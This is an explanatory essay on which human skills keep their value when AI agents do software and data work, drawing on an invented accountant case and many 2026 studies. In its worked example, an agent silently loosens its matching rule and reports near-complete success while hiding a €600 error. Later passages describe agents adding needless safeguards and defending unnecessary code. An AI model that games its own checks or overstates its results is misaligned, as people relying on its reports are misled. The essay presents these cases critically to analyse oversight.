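# Which human skills remain valuable when AI agents perform the work

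## What is left for people when an agent executes the work

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in repeated steps to finish a task, with little or no instruction between steps. Agents now write software, analyse data and prepare documents, which people used to do themselves. People still decide what agents should work on, check the results and take responsibility for them. Which human skills stay valuable depends on how much of the work agents take over and how much the remaining work affects the result.

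Earlier AI tools left more of the work with the user. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) traces AI's entry into programming to 2021, when it amounted to a powerful autocomplete. The model proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed, and the programmer accepted them or kept typing. A chatbot can write a whole program on request, but the user still has to copy it into a file, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. An agent does those steps too. The model receives the request and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command. It writes a call to one of them, and the software around the model, known as a harness, carries out the call and returns the output. The model uses that output to choose its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

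Huang and colleagues counted a product as an agent only if it could change the code directly, and they left out chat pages in a web browser. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, distinguishes more generally between a tool, which helps with a task that a person carries out, and an agent, which takes an intention, plans, works through the steps and returns a result for review. The distinction depends on who has to take the next step. A product's appearance is a poor guide to this, because people can also use an agent through a chat window.

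### One task from start to finish

Suppose an accountant who cannot program spends two days at the end of each month reconciling her company's cash account. She pairs the entries in the company's ledger with those in the bank's statement and explains whatever remains, such as an uncashed cheque. She decides to ask an agent to write a small program that does the pairing.

That decision is itself work. She could have had the agent chase overdue customers, bought a finished reconciliation product, or asked whether every account needs reconciling every month. Choosing the task takes judgement, which means deciding which goals to pursue and which trade-offs to accept when no available test settles the matter.

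Next she writes a specification, a statement of what the result must do and what counts as finished. She names the two files and asks for a list of paired entries and a list of leftovers. Not knowing programmers' vocabulary hurts her less than one might expect. Alenezi describes an experiment in which researchers took beginning students' failed requests for code and replaced the informal words with the correct technical terms. Most of the requests still failed. Requests were more likely to succeed when they told the model more about inputs, outputs, unusual cases and limits. Students who got stuck tended to reword their requests without adding information. Knowing what to add is largely a matter of domain understanding, or knowledge of the field the task belongs to, and the accountant has plenty. Even so, she doesn't think to mention that her company's card processor keeps a 3% fee from every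 sale before passing on the money, because the fact is so familiar to her.

The agent then carries out the task, which used to require a programmer. It opens the files, finds that their date formats differ, writes a script, runs it and fixes an error. It also finds that the card sales don't pair up, because the ledger has €500 where the bank has €485. So it loosens the rule to pair amounts within 5% of each other. A few minutes later it reports that it has paired 412 of 415 entries.

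Verification means establishing whether the agent's result meets both the specification and the need behind it. The accountant's script ran and produced the lists she asked for, but they did not meet her need. She knew that a reconciliation has to explain the whole difference between the two closing balances, and the three leftover entries left €600 unexplained. The loose 5% rule had hidden a €15 fee on each of forty card sales. If she had accepted the result, the books would have shown €600 of cash that the company did not have and omitted €600 of expenses. She found the fault without reading the code, and a programmer who read it but knew no accounting might have thought the 5% rule sensible.

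To correct a fault, she has to trace it to its cause and say what should happen instead. She tells the agent to split each card payment into a sale and a fee, to pair only exact amounts, and to stop with a warning if the balances do not agree to the cent. Then she checks again. Sometimes it is better to make the change by hand than to keep instructing the agent. Developers were often doing this in autumn 2025, when Huang and colleagues asked 99 experienced developers how frequently they had to modify an agent's code. The answers averaged the midpoint of a scale from "never" to "always".

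Finally, she signs the reconciliation. If an auditor asks in March why card fees jumped in October, she has to answer. That takes enough understanding to explain and defend the result, but it is also partly a role that somebody has to fill, whether or not they are good at it. Alenezi, whose article synthesises other people's research and includes no new experiment, counts accountability, along with specification and verification, among the competencies that should outlast any particular generation of tools.

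### How developers supervise agents

The accountant is an invented case. The best source of observed cases is software development, where people have delegated to agents longest. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) started from Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people oversee automated machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor goes through five stages: plan the job, teach it to the machine as commands, monitor the machine, intervene when something goes wrong, and learn from the episode. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether this still fits when the machine works out for itself how to do the job.

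The researchers recruited 19 developers who had at least three years' experience and regularly used agents. Each developer brought a task from a real project and worked on it for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's stages and asked each developer to draw a diagram of their own way of supervising, with whatever stages and loops they thought it had. Three of the researchers built a first framework from eight sessions and tested it against each of the next eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop. They stopped recruiting when new sessions no longer changed the framework, which by then had seven stages.

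| Stage | What the developer does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits, success criteria and approach, often over several drafts | The agent starts work |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Review, or a new Plan if the run has gone badly wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | Monitor or Review |
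| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests, tries out the feature | Acceptance, Teach or Manual Fix |
| Teach | Sends the agent further instructions | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Writes lessons into files that guide later runs | The next Plan |

The developers' work differs from Sheridan's account in three ways. Sheridan's supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands. An agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so the first round of teaching becomes part of planning and only corrective teaching remains. Sheridan treated judging the outcome as part of monitoring, but the developers described it as a separate job, because a plan never includes everything they want and they can see what is missing only in the finished work. The accountant's card fees were one example. Finally, Sheridan's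 supervisor learned from experience, while the developers wrote much of what they had learned into files for the agent.

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to sort what developers say in public. With a language model's help, they narrowed 41,757 posts from three Reddit forums, made between May and August 2026, to 102 long threads. In the first 30 threads they coded, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, including 366 on Review, 230 on Update Assets and 204 on Plan. Manual Fix, the one stage in which a person does the execution, had 40. These counts measure what people discuss, which may differ a good deal from how they spend their time. Three demands recurred in the threads: holding the agent to what the developer intended, getting code that is decent quality as well as working, and continuing to understand a system they had not written themselves.

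The developers coped partly by putting more effort into planning and partly by delegating supervision to other agents. They delegated Review more than any other stage. Some had one company's model check the work of another's, and some set up a loop in which one agent reviewed and another made repairs until the reviewer found no more problems. So the work in all seven stages still has to be done, but not necessarily by people.

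The researchers acknowledge that showing the developers Sheridan's stages before they drew their own may have made their diagrams more like his. The study also did not test which ways of supervising give better results. The developers arrived with a task already chosen, and the sessions ended when the code was done or time ran out, so their stages were unlikely to include choosing the task or answering for it later.

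A year earlier, Huang and colleagues had observed 13 experienced developers who put a similar emphasis on planning and checking. Nine were working in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing unfamiliar work and behaved more like the accountant. They stated the requirements and did not necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically.

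### What agents can do in December 2026

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent that worked unattended for 11 hours at Google on an existing program of about 205,000 lines. The run cut the time the software needs to prepare long sessions by about 40%. Google's engineers shipped two of the agent's optimisations and rejected four in review. The run was a showcase for a new model and is unlikely to be typical, which makes the four rejections more interesting than the gains.

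Agents' performance varies sharply with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a trained model. Finding a new idea is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether recent models could invent a training technique to match one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The test used only one technique for comparison, and such results age quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment from the independent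 evaluator METR, found in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Inside the companies that build the models, agents write most of the code. At Google as a whole, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two figures are compatible because the first measures how much code AI writes and the second counts changes that needed a person. An agent can write nearly every line of a change that would have gone wrong without one sentence from an engineer. The 88% also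 doesn't measure how many hours people put in, since a sentence and a day's rewriting would each count as one change.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that agents were automating some components of AI research while humans remained involved, and that the research had not accelerated significantly from end to end. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in an interview on 29 November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These positions are hard to reconcile fully, though either the facts or the emphasis may have changed in the weeks between them.

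### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when one can take the other's place, and complements when more of one makes the other worth more. The agent substitutes for the freelance programmer who might have written the accountant's script, and it lowers what she would pay him. It complements her knowledge of accounts, which can now produce a script for every account she thinks worth the trouble, so her time for specifying and checking becomes scarce. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one per cent. At zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI and human effort in software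 production, and find that large gains in writing code shrink on the way to actual releases because human steps hold them up. In a standard textbook formula, output is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI's input, H is human effort, the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are an assumption. With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by no more than 26%. Going beyond that limit takes more or better human effort, which is why automating one step can raise the price of the skills that the remaining steps need.

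The remaining work can become more valuable, but this isn't guaranteed. The freelance programmer who no longer writes scripts may offer to check them instead, but if enough people can do that, competition holds the price down. Demand may not grow either. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total usage. If nobody wants more reconciliations, quicker scripts may just mean fewer hours of paid work around them. Even where a skill becomes more productive, how much of the gain reaches the worker's pay depends on how wages are set. Agents may also take over the remaining step, as is already happening where developers delegate their reviews. The accountant's knowledge of card fees saved the company from a €600 error in the first month, but once she has written the rule into the agent's instructions, the next month's run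 no longer depends on her remembering it.

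## Knowing the problem domain

The accountant found and corrected the agent's mistake with card fees because they understood the domain. This understanding can also help a person write a more precise specification before a run and choose which checks to request. For example, asking the agent whether the balances agree to the cent is more useful than asking it to check its work.

Without this knowledge, agents can get stuck on work they could otherwise do. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers (not the same 19 as in Park and colleagues' study) use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of tacit knowledge, which people rely on but haven't written down.

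### What expertise changes in a session

The most extensive figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent for programming and other computer work. Its researchers analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Slightly more than half the sessions were spent writing, fixing or testing code. The rest covered running software, planning, exploring existing systems, analysing data and writing documents. To protect privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's own models, read and classified each session, and the researchers saw only aggregates.

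The model rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating covers only the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python, but who states the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

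The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

Experts got more work out of each prompt, typically 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the two groups were doing. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 63% more output, compared with a fivefold difference before the controls. Getting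 more output per prompt is also an advantage only if the output is correct.

Anthropic used two measures of success. The looser one required the model to judge that the user had achieved at least part of their goal. The stricter one, verified success, required full success and at least one hard sign of it in the transcript, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project's code or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad kind of user. They looked separately at sessions where the transcript clearly showed something going wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

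| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

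Experts and novices ran into different kinds of trouble. Anthropic notes that experts hit trouble less often, and that the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Novices were more likely to be stuck on routine problems, which, if anything, should have made recovery easier for them.

Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than the software group, perhaps because they were readier to tell Claude when they were satisfied, which counts as a sign of success. Lawyers and managers who choose to use a coding agent are probably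 unusual in their professions, so the small gap doesn't mean any professional could do as well.

### Why a working knowledge gets most of the way

Verified success roughly doubles between novice and intermediate, then rises by at most five points. Anthropic concludes that competence brings most of the benefit and mastery adds only a little. The study doesn't test why, but one likely reason is that most tasks need only knowledge that anyone working in the field has. The accountant caught the agent's mistake with a principle that accounting students learn early, so a specialist in the accounts of multinational groups would have done no better. The agent also has a good deal of textbook knowledge, so a user who can say what they want and recognise a plainly wrong answer supplies much of what is missing. A novice may be unable to do either.

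The other reason is how success is measured. Deep expertise matters most in unusual cases, which barely affect an average even when they have serious consequences. A mistake that neither the user nor Claude notices also looks like a success in the transcript. Suppose a student had run the accountant's task and thanked the agent for its 412 pairs. The session would probably have counted as a verified success, even though the books would have included €600 that didn't exist. Experts catch more mistakes of this kind, so the true gap between them and intermediates may be wider than five points.

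A different flaw could make the gap between novices and everyone else look too wide. One model judges both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a single event can raise both ratings. Asking for tests is a sign of expertise, and if the tests pass, they also count as a hard sign of success, even if the code would have been just as good without them. This can't explain the whole gap, because partial success requires no hard sign and still rises with expertise, from 77% to over 90%. But a smooth session may also make its user look more knowledgeable.

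Anthropic could check only some of these classifications. Automatic records confirmed that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code, but no such record exists for expertise. The company also could not see what happened to the work afterwards. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects and found that only 59% of the code agents produced ended up in the changes users saved. Comparing that share between novices and experts would be a firmer test than asking a model whether the session went well.

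The study also leaves out automated runs and sessions inside other companies' code editors. Nobody can correct an unattended agent halfway, so experts have to put what they know into the specification and the checks beforehand. The returns to expertise could be quite different in unattended runs. Finally, Anthropic sells the tool, so it is convenient for the company to find that agents reward knowledgeable workers rather than replace them. That doesn't make the finding false, but outsiders cannot check it against the private transcripts.

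### Experience and the acceptance of agents' code

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found a similar pattern in another company's data without using a model to rate expertise. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the study covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. For every additional 6.6 years of work experience, developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often. If the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's changes, a developer with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code.

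With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced developers accepted more suggestions. In earlier experiments, AI assistants had also tended to help beginners most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one in which AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices. A plausible explanation is that an assistant offers help in the middle of a task, when a beginner is short of ideas, whereas an agent needs a good description of the task before it starts. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar described the change as a shift from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

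Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, though. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Schulz wrote for Cursor, suggests that experienced developers may be better at using agents, more confident in judging the code, or working on better-defined tasks. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, presumably not because they understood it better. Sarkar also found that organisations merged 39% more code changes after the agent became Cursor's default, with no significant rise in the share they later reversed. However, that comparison involved only 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without. The agent first appeared in November 2024, so all these figures come from much weaker models than today's.

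Randomisation would deal with some of these problems. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a trial with 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm, including people in sales and marketing who do not normally write code. Each participant gets a weaker or a stronger AI, except that some of those who can code may get none. Half the tasks present the requirements as a formal assignment, and the other half scatter the same information through an interview with a non-technical person. The researchers predict that AI will help less on the interview tasks and that people with more expertise will benefit more from it. The registration contains no results. Its measures of expertise cover coding knowledge, experience and general mental abilities, but not knowledge of the field that the software serves, so the trial will provide better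 evidence on extracting requirements than on knowing the domain.

### Mistakes that only a convention makes wrong

Some code runs without errors and is wrong only because it doesn't follow a profession's practice. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) ran three experiments, each using five short Python functions with one such fault planted in each. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. Separately, Zietsman ran automated tests that defined the correct behaviour, and these caught every fault.

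The first experiment used ordinary programming mistakes, such as miscounting the items on a page, and Claude found all of them every time. The second used mistakes that broke domain conventions. One function calculated the charge for part of a year's insurance by dividing by 365, when the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. If a customer cancels a €1,200 policy after 183 of its 366 days in a leap year, they owe half the premium, or €600. The function charges €601.64, a tiny error that an insurer would repeat on every such policy.

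Claude flagged the 365 in all five reviews, probably because programmers already treat that number as a warning sign. It did less well when the code contained no such sign. One function estimated an interest rate between two known rates using a straight line, whereas bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, Claude raised an irrelevant concern about the order of the data and declared the function correct.

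In the third experiment, four reviewing tools built on models from three companies checked five new functions. By a count of the published results, 57 of the 100 reviews found the fault. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Google's Gemini caught this every time, while Claude missed it every time and described the swapped figures as the official ones. Another function broke the rule that a hospital may not record the external cause of an injury as the patient's principal diagnosis, and no model caught this in any review.

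These experiments are very small, with 15 functions in all, and Zietsman chose the faults to test a hypothesis and aimed the tests at them. The results were also fragile. Removing one unused line from a function cut a model's catches from five out of five to two. No human experts reviewed the code, so nobody knows how many of the faults they would have found. Models released since March 2026 may well know the bond-market convention. But as Zietsman points out, the hardest case is an unpublished internal company policy, and more training on public text won't help with that.

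### People with agents against agents alone

Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, tested domain understanding on a larger scale, in data science. They built 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as forecasting which patients will return to hospital and which insurance claims are fraudulent. In October 2025, 29 teams, with 80 members in total, competed on these problems for ten days and could use any AI tools. The researchers later gave the same problems to three agents working alone.

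Each entry's score depended on its rank. With n entries to a problem, the one in place r scored (n + 1 − r)/n, so second place out of 20 earned 0.95. A team that skipped a problem got zero. The best team averaged 0.860. The agents averaged 0.510, 0.458 and 0.382, which put them ninth to eleventh. Luo and colleagues emphasise how far the agents fell short of the best teams, but the agents beat most of the field. The median team scored 0.156, partly because skipped problems counted as zero.

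The teams' reports describe some of what people added. In healthcare, several teams compared patients' vital signs with normal ranges and tracked how quickly the patients recovered. In banking, some built in the thresholds that lenders use to judge credit risk. The agents tended to apply the same standard methods to the main table of data and made poor use of the accompanying images and documents. Multiple teams found that accepting an agent's elaborate proposals uncritically made their predictions worse.

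The contest favoured people in two ways. Each agent had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 attempts. The researchers also invented the data so that standard methods would do badly, and hid useful information where an expert would think to look. Such data can fairly test whether agents can use domain knowledge, but they can't show how often real business data require it. Luo and colleagues also conclude that people with AI outperform people alone, which the contest could not establish because it had no group working without AI.

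### Handing the knowledge to the agent

Much of the knowledge that helped these teams could be written on one page. Normal ranges for pulse and blood pressure are in any nursing textbook, and an agent can apply them once somebody points out that they matter. Zietsman came across this by accident when code comments in the first version of the insurance experiment stated the conventions. The reviewing model only had to compare the code with the comments, so Zietsman had to delete the comments to find out what the model knew without them.

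Developers now package such knowledge in folders called "skills", which contain written instructions and sometimes small programs, templates or worked examples. The harness makes a folder available when a task needs it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these folders on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 combinations of model and harness. The folders could describe how to handle a class of problem but could not contain the answer to a particular task. The folders raised the agents' average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

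The gain was 29 percentage points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics, where models have probably learned more of the procedures. Folders with three or fewer parts worked better than exhaustive ones. The average may overstate the benefit, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the folders made no measurable difference. Even with an expert's instructions, agents failed about half of all attempts and two-thirds of those in finance.

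An expert's programs may help models more than the expert's written explanations. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, tested each separately on 12 kinds of investment task. Explanations alone raised the average score by 5.6 points out of 100, and programs alone by 19.5. Models could describe a calculation well enough but had trouble copying a table of 900 numbers from one step to the next without small errors, and an expert's program made the copying unnecessary. Explanations mattered more when the hard part was knowing the procedure or the required form of the answer.

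So far, agents have been poor at writing such instructions for themselves. When Li and colleagues had agents prepare their own folders before starting, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no folder, partly because some of the instructions were confidently wrong. That may be changing. *Skill∞* (2026) presents a method that automatically improves a generic text. On the SkillsBench tasks, the resulting instructions brought the pass rate to 60.7%, against 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. The method came first in three of the eight fields, namely software, media and mathematics. Automatic improvement requires a way to score each attempt, and in many workplaces only a person who knows the field can say which attempts were good.

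If an expert's instructions work without the expert, colleagues who know less can use them too, and the expert's advantage on that task should shrink. How much it shrinks is unknown, because none of these benchmarks tests a novice using an expert's folder. Anthropic suggests watching whether the returns to expertise fall over time, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply the judgement that users now provide.

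Good instructions for each step do not guarantee a good final result. Bek and colleagues also joined their investment tasks into a nine-stage process that produced a portfolio for a client, whose mandate limited what the portfolio could hold. The agent had the expert's materials throughout and used its own results from each stage in the next. Its portfolios were close to the mathematical optimum, but none of the 33 kept to the client's mandate, even though every stage had passed its check.

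Written rules also cover only the cases somebody foresaw. Suppose the accountant's card processor starts deducting disputed payments from the money it passes on. Her rule about the 3% fee no longer explains the difference, and the program stops with the warning she asked for. A current agent may well suggest the right cause, since disputed card payments are common knowledge. But if the cause is a discount the sales director agreed with one customer over lunch, the agent has no record of it, and the accountant has to know about it or know whom to ask.

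## Reading code that an agent wrote

The accountant caught the hidden fees without reading the script because she had a total to check it against. Most software changes have no such total. A change can give the right output today and still be wrong for the rest of the system, and often somebody has to read the code to find out. Developers usually do this on a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and comment on before someone merges it into the shared codebase. Agents now write many pull requests, and developers disagree about whether people should still read them.

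### A change that passes its tests

Suppose the accountant's company runs an online shop. A developer there asks an agent to show customers, on the cancellation page, how much money they will get back. The agent adds this function to the page's code, along with a test:

```python
def refund_due(order):
    days = (date.today() - order.paid_on).days
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    return order.total - order.shipping
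```

The function counts the days since the customer paid. After 30 days it returns zero, and before that it returns the order's total less the shipping. The test sets up an €80 order, including €5 for shipping, that a customer paid for ten days ago. It expects €75 and passes.

A skilled reader first traces the data to find out where `order.total` comes from and what can change it. In this shop, the checkout sets it once. When customer service refunds part of an order, such as €20 for a broken mug, the system records the refund in a separate list and does not change the total. After that refund, the customer will see €75 on the page when only €55 is due.

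Next, the reader traces the control flow, meaning which part of the program calls which, and when. Only the cancellation page calls `refund_due`. The payment itself goes through an older function, `refunds.amount`, which applies the same 30-day rule and also subtracts earlier refunds. The reader then has to work out the intent. The agent duplicated a rule the shop already had and put the copy in display code, probably because it never opened the file that contains the older function. The page might instead have been meant to show a rough estimate, but nothing in the request suggests that.

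The reader can also predict what the copied function will break. If the company extends the refund period to 60 days in the run-up to Christmas, somebody will edit `refunds.amount`, but the page will still show no refund for 45-day-old orders. The agent's test will still pass because it tests the copy. The fix is to delete the new function and call the old one.

Most of this depends on knowing that the older function exists, or on suspecting that a shop that already pays refunds must have one somewhere. Such familiarity with a particular codebase takes time to acquire. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research from before agents in which the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose over the first year. It also cites a study in which parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

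### Ignorance and paranoia

In *You have to beat the models at something*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) reports rarely seeing agents make simple logic errors any more. Some of their remaining mistakes come from ignorance, such as rewriting something the codebase already has or making a change in the wrong system. Others come from what Goedecke calls paranoia. For example, an agent may check three times for a bad value in a setting that nobody ever changes, or build an elaborate mechanism to avoid showing data that is ten milliseconds old.

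A clever engineer might do the same in their first week. Goedecke doesn't expect better coding ability to fix this, because an agent starts each task without experience of working on the system. That would change if models could learn continuously or take in far more information at once. Until then, catching these mistakes takes familiarity with the codebase and the confidence to disagree with agents, which can write persuasive defences of code that nobody needs.

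This is one engineer's opinion, but the survey results from Huang and colleagues are consistent with it. Seventeen respondents called agents unsuitable for fitting new work into existing or legacy code, and three called them suitable. Sixty-five of the 99 said their own expertise was critical to using agents well. The researchers had recruited people who followed AI projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, so the respondents were not sceptics. However, they were describing the agents of autumn 2025.

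METR (2026) measured how often agent-written code passes automated tests but isn't good enough to merge. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects that grades each repair with automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 agent-written repairs, most of which had passed, and 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged. They didn't know which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the agents' passing repairs. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better instructions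 could fix many of the faults.

Farrag's results complicate Goedecke's argument. If agents were especially ignorant of the codebase, reviewers should have to point them to existing code more often than they do with people. Farrag wrote a program that searched for such pointers in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects. It found that 6.5% of the comments named something that already existed outside the change. The odds rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, so a 5% share in a project with 100 files would become about 6.6% in one with 1,000. But people's pull requests showed a similar pattern. Agents received slightly more pointers than people did, by a margin that Farrag had defined in advance as negligible.

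That is not conclusive, because many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who knows the project and may have already removed the worst duplicates. The program also misses many references, and it can count only what reviewers noticed, so it finds nothing when a reviewer doesn't mention `refunds.amount` because they have never heard of it.

Agents' code may also be harder to read well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of how agents affect review from blog posts and Reddit threads by working developers, which the researchers sorted using language models. Some developers complain that agents' code looks polished, which tempts reviewers to relax. Another complaint is that reviewers can't ask the author why the code is the way it is, so they have to guess the intent before judging whether the code fulfils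 it. These complaints reflect what developers believe, and the researchers present them as hypotheses to test.

### The case for leaving it unread

Some developers no longer read the code their agents write. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods of Peter Steinberger, who later joined OpenAI. He ran about a hundred agents at once on one codebase, and neither read the code nor kept track of individual tasks.

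There are good arguments for working this way. Users experience what a program does and never see its code. A test checks that behaviour after every change, whereas a reviewer may look only once. One more test in the shop, comparing the amount on the page with the amount paid for an order with an earlier refund, would have caught the agent's mistake and guarded against its return. An agent can also search a large codebase for anything resembling a refund rule much faster than a person can, so its ignorance of the codebase may be partly due to not having searched.

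Models also find faults that people miss. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, said that skilled people using AI had discovered deep security flaws that no earlier tool had found. But according to Michels and colleagues, curl also received so many worthless AI-written bug reports that Stenberg closed the project's reward scheme after six years. In Zietsman's small experiments, models had little trouble finding ordinary programming mistakes.

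Human review is often less thorough than the word "review" implies. Research cited by Farrag found that understanding the change was already reviewers' main difficulty at Microsoft in 2013, and many developers in Agarwal and colleagues' sources admit to skimming as the volume of code grows. If the realistic alternative is a tired skim, an agent's review may well be better.

Goedecke rejects agents as a replacement for human reviewers because a second copy of the same model will make the same assumptions. Models from other companies also lack experience of the system, and Goedecke adds that their training encourages them to find something to criticise every time. If one agent criticises and another repairs in a loop, they can therefore add thousands of lines of needless precautions. This objection is strongest when the reviewing agent sees only the change. An agent told to look for other code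 that calculates refunds has a good chance of finding `refunds.amount`, but somebody has to think of telling it to look.

Agent review can also be expensive at scale. Michels and colleagues report that three developers ran about a hundred agents to review every pull request, problem report and saved change, and OpenAI billed them $1.3 million for 30 days. The developers defended the bill as the intended cost of working that way.

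### Compilers and agents

People who don't read agents' code sometimes compare it to a compiler's output. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Most programmers never read those instructions, and nobody thinks they're careless for it. On this view, ordinary code is becoming another layer that people can ignore.

The comparison holds when something other than the code defines what the code must do. If the shop wants its old order system rewritten in a newer language, the old system is an almost complete specification. The team can run both versions on a year of real orders and compare every amount. Reading the code also matters little for a script that draws one chart, if its user can check the chart and then throw the script away.

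The comparison is weaker in everyday work. A programming language has exact rules, so a compiler that changes what a program means has a bug, but a request in English leaves many questions open. The developer's request did not mention earlier refunds, so the agent had to settle how to handle them without identifying the question. Compilers also have so many users that one has probably already found and reported any serious fault, whereas only one shop uses `refund_due`.

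Developers keep source code and regenerate the compiled instructions from it after each change. When an agent writes the code, they usually keep the code and discard the request, so the next agent builds on whatever is there, including the second refund rule. A team could instead keep a detailed specification and have an agent regenerate everything from it, but two runs might fill gaps in the specification differently, and customers would notice the differences.

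Some programmers read even compiler output. When they need the most speed from a function that runs often, they inspect the instructions for that function and skip the rest.

### How much people review, and what they ask for

As AI tools spread, discussion of each pull request roughly quadrupled in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running AI models. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) covers 33,228 pull requests that the projects merged up to June 2026. In vLLM, the average number of comments per pull request rose from 0.87 in 2023 to 3.63 since January 2025. The median pull request stayed at about 20 added lines, so larger changes don't explain the rise.

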